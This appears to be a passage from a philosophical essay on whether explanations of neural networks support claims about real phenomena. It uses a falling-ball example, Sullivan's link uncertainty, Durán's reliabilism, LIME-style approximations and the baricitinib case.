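In the third case, the network agrees with the phenomenon on every input and relies on nothing irrelevant. This is still not enough, as a falling ball shows. A ball dropped from rest falls about 4.9 cm in the first tenth of a second. If we take this distance as the unit, it falls 3 units in the next tenth, then 5, then 7. Suppose two networks perfectly predict the total distance fallen from the time since release.

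| Tenths of a second | Adding network | Squaring network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 4 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The adding network keeps a steadily growing number and adds it to the distance so far. The ball falls in roughly the same way, since it speeds up steadily and each stretch of the fall begins where the last one ended. The squaring network multiplies the time by itself. An explanation that reports this is faithful to the squaring network but false of the ball, because nothing in the ball records when it was released.

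The difference matters if someone catches the ball after two tenths of a second and immediately drops it again. A person who thinks the total time of the fall determines the distance will expect 16 units, or 78 cm, after four tenths of a second. But catching the ball reduces its speed to zero, so the steps start again from 1. The ball falls 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 8 units, or 39 cm.

Both networks score perfectly on reliability and faithfulness. A scientist who believes her network's explanation will be right about the ball if she happens to have the adding network, and wrong if she has the squaring network. Oh and Jin conclude that the scientist with the adding network is merely lucky and does not know how the ball falls.

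The scores still count as evidence even if they are compatible with a false conclusion, because most good evidence is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's miracle argument suggests that a network which predicts many new cases has probably learned something real. For example, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), networks trained on protein sequences learn to represent the proteins' structure. But researchers can check this because biologists have determined many protein structures in other ways.

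How strongly the scores support an explanation of the world depends on how often accurate networks work like their targets, and Oh and Jin think they usually don't. Suppose researchers trained 20 networks on simulated systems and checked whether each followed the simulated steps. If 18 did, it would be reasonable to expect a network trained on a similar natural system to work like its target too, but not if only 2 did. Either result would come from outside the chain, so Oh and Jin are right that the chain needs outside evidence.

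Their conclusion also holds better for mechanisms than for what would happen under different conditions. A third network might predict interrupted falls by squaring the length of each uninterrupted stretch and adding the results, which gives 2² + 2² = 8. The network would still not work like the ball, but people could use it to find out what happens when someone catches the ball.

### Building the mechanism into the network

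One reply to Oh and Jin is to allow only networks whose parts match those of the phenomenon. For the ball, a designer could require the network to add up the distance step by step. A faithful explanation of the network would then describe steps that the ball goes through.

Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that the designer already had to know about the steps. The requirement also doesn't specify how the network carries out each addition, which may be nothing like the way gravity speeds up a ball. If the designer specified every detail in advance, there would be nothing left to discover.

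In a case between these extremes, the designer fixes the steps but not their sizes, and the network can learn from the data that each step is 2 units longer than the last. This is a discovery about the ball, although it depends on the designer being right about the steps.

### Evidence for the link

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that a network can help people understand a phenomenon even if they don't fully understand the network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon.

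Her first example is a checkerboard model rather than a network. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on the board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed coins to stay where they were in a minority. This showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, but there was no evidence that they had done so in any real one. Studies published in 1991 and 1992 provided limited evidence that they had. This made the model a better explanation of real segregation without revealing anything new about how the model works.

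Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally hard to understand:

- One recognizes melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is fairly strong.
- One predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link is weaker.
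- One guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although they noted that the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose. Here the link is very weak.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but understanding the network may matter too. Räz and Beisbart object that the two are hard to separate, because people who don't know which features a network uses can't tell whether it is right for the wrong reasons. The X-ray study supports their objection. Even the melanoma network could in principle be relying on a ruler that doctors place next to suspicious moles, and knowing how melanomas look would not reveal this.

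Räz and Beisbart also set a higher standard for explanatory understanding, which they think requires something close to a how-actually explanation. They allow that networks can provide a weaker kind, called objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how things in a field are connected, even if only statistically. Oh and Jin agree, but add that a feature reported in an explanation needs some outside support even to count as a serious hypothesis. This requirement is easy to meet, since being testable can be enough.

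Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats networks as phenomenological models, like Snell's law. This view suits the squaring network well. It is a true and important law that the distance a ball falls grows with the square of the time, even though the ball doesn't compute a square.

### When reliability is enough

A doctor who only wants to know whether a patient has an infection may not need to know how the network works. Durán holds in *Beyond Transparency* (2026) that people are justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, meaning it tends to give true results over an appropriate range of cases. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, but not for claims about mechanisms.

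Durán holds that a system needs more than accurate predictions to be reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.95 on a common measure of accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original photographs must have contained some pattern, but that pattern need not have anything to do with crime. Durán considers the network unreliable because it has no connection to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime.

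He judges reliability by technical performance, by how well the system and its results fit with scientific knowledge, and by whether they stand up to debate among scientists. The last two criteria bring in much of the outside evidence that Oh and Jin ask for. So their disagreement is partly about the word "reliable", which Oh and Jin use only for a match between predictions and outcomes.

### Simplified explanations of networks

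Some philosophers defend explanations that are not entirely faithful even to the network. LIME, a popular method, approximates a network near one input with a simple formula that adds up the effects of different features. Rudin's objections to stand-ins also apply to LIME. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) answers such objections by arguing that idealized scientific models also misrepresent their targets but still help people understand those targets. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) compares such explanations to a subway map, which distorts distances but has to show the right lines and stations.

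The squaring network shows how this can work. Near four tenths of a second, a simple approximation of it is

distance ≈ 8 × time − 16

Between 3.5 and 4.5 tenths of a second, the formula is wrong by at most 0.25 units, or about 1.2 cm. At one tenth it gives −8 units, which is absurd. Within its limits, the formula also correctly describes how fast the ball is falling at four tenths, which is 8 units per tenth of a second, or 3.9 metres per second. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that approximations with clear limits can help people understand a phenomenon, provided that evidence connects them to its real causes.

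The formula applies to the ball because it describes how the network's output changes with its input, and the network's outputs match the ball's positions. The network's inner steps don't have to match anything in the ball. Even a correct description of outputs may reveal only a correlation, as with the markers on the X-rays. Páez and Fleisher are mainly concerned with understanding networks, so their arguments don't settle whether a simplified explanation also applies to the world.

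### Finding evidence outside the network

Oh and Jin leave open exactly how much outside evidence is enough, but they mention three main sources:

- **Theory.** Radiologists know that an infection can cloud the lungs and can't change a marker on the image. This can rule out a feature quickly, although a theory may be wrong or have nothing to say about a new one.
- **Systems with a known structure.** If a method finds the right mechanism in similar systems that scientists already understand, its results for a new one deserve more trust.
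- **Experiments on the phenomenon.** Catching the ball is an example. Editing an X-ray shows what the network relies on, but only a change to the patient or the disease can show what causes what.

Scientists gathered evidence of the first and third kinds for baricitinib, an arthritis drug. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) describes how a team led by Peter Richardson looked for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The team used BenevolentAI, a system that searches a large graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The case illustrates only the last step, from a system's result to a claim about the world, because BenevolentAI is not a network that somebody had to explain afterwards.

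The graph suggested that baricitinib could help in two ways. The drug might make it harder for the virus to enter cells by acting on the proteins AAK1 and GAK, and it might block immune signals that pass through the proteins JAK1 and JAK2. Both ideas fitted what biologists already knew about these proteins.

Other researchers, led by Favalli, objected that blocking the JAK signals would also weaken the body's defences against viruses and might allow other viral infections, such as herpes. Richardson agreed that patients with weak immune systems should not take the drug. After the exchange, Favalli's team reconsidered its position, and according to Durán, further laboratory tests supported Richardson's position.

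If patients in a trial recover more often with baricitinib, this is good evidence that the drug works, but either of the two mechanisms could be responsible. To find out whether the drug keeps the virus out of cells, researchers could give it to cells in a dish, where there is no immune system to affect, and count how many become infected.
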